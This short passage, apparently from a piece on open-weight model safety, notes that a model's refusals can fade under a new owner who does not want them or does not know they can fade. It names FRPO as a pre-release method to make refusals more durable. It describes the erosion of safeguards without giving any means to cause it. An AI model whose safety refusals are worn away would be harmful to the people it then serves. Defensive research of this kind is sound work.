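None of this protects a model whose new owner doesn't want the refusals or doesn't know they can fade. In those cases, the developer can only try to make refusals more durable before release, for example with FRPO.
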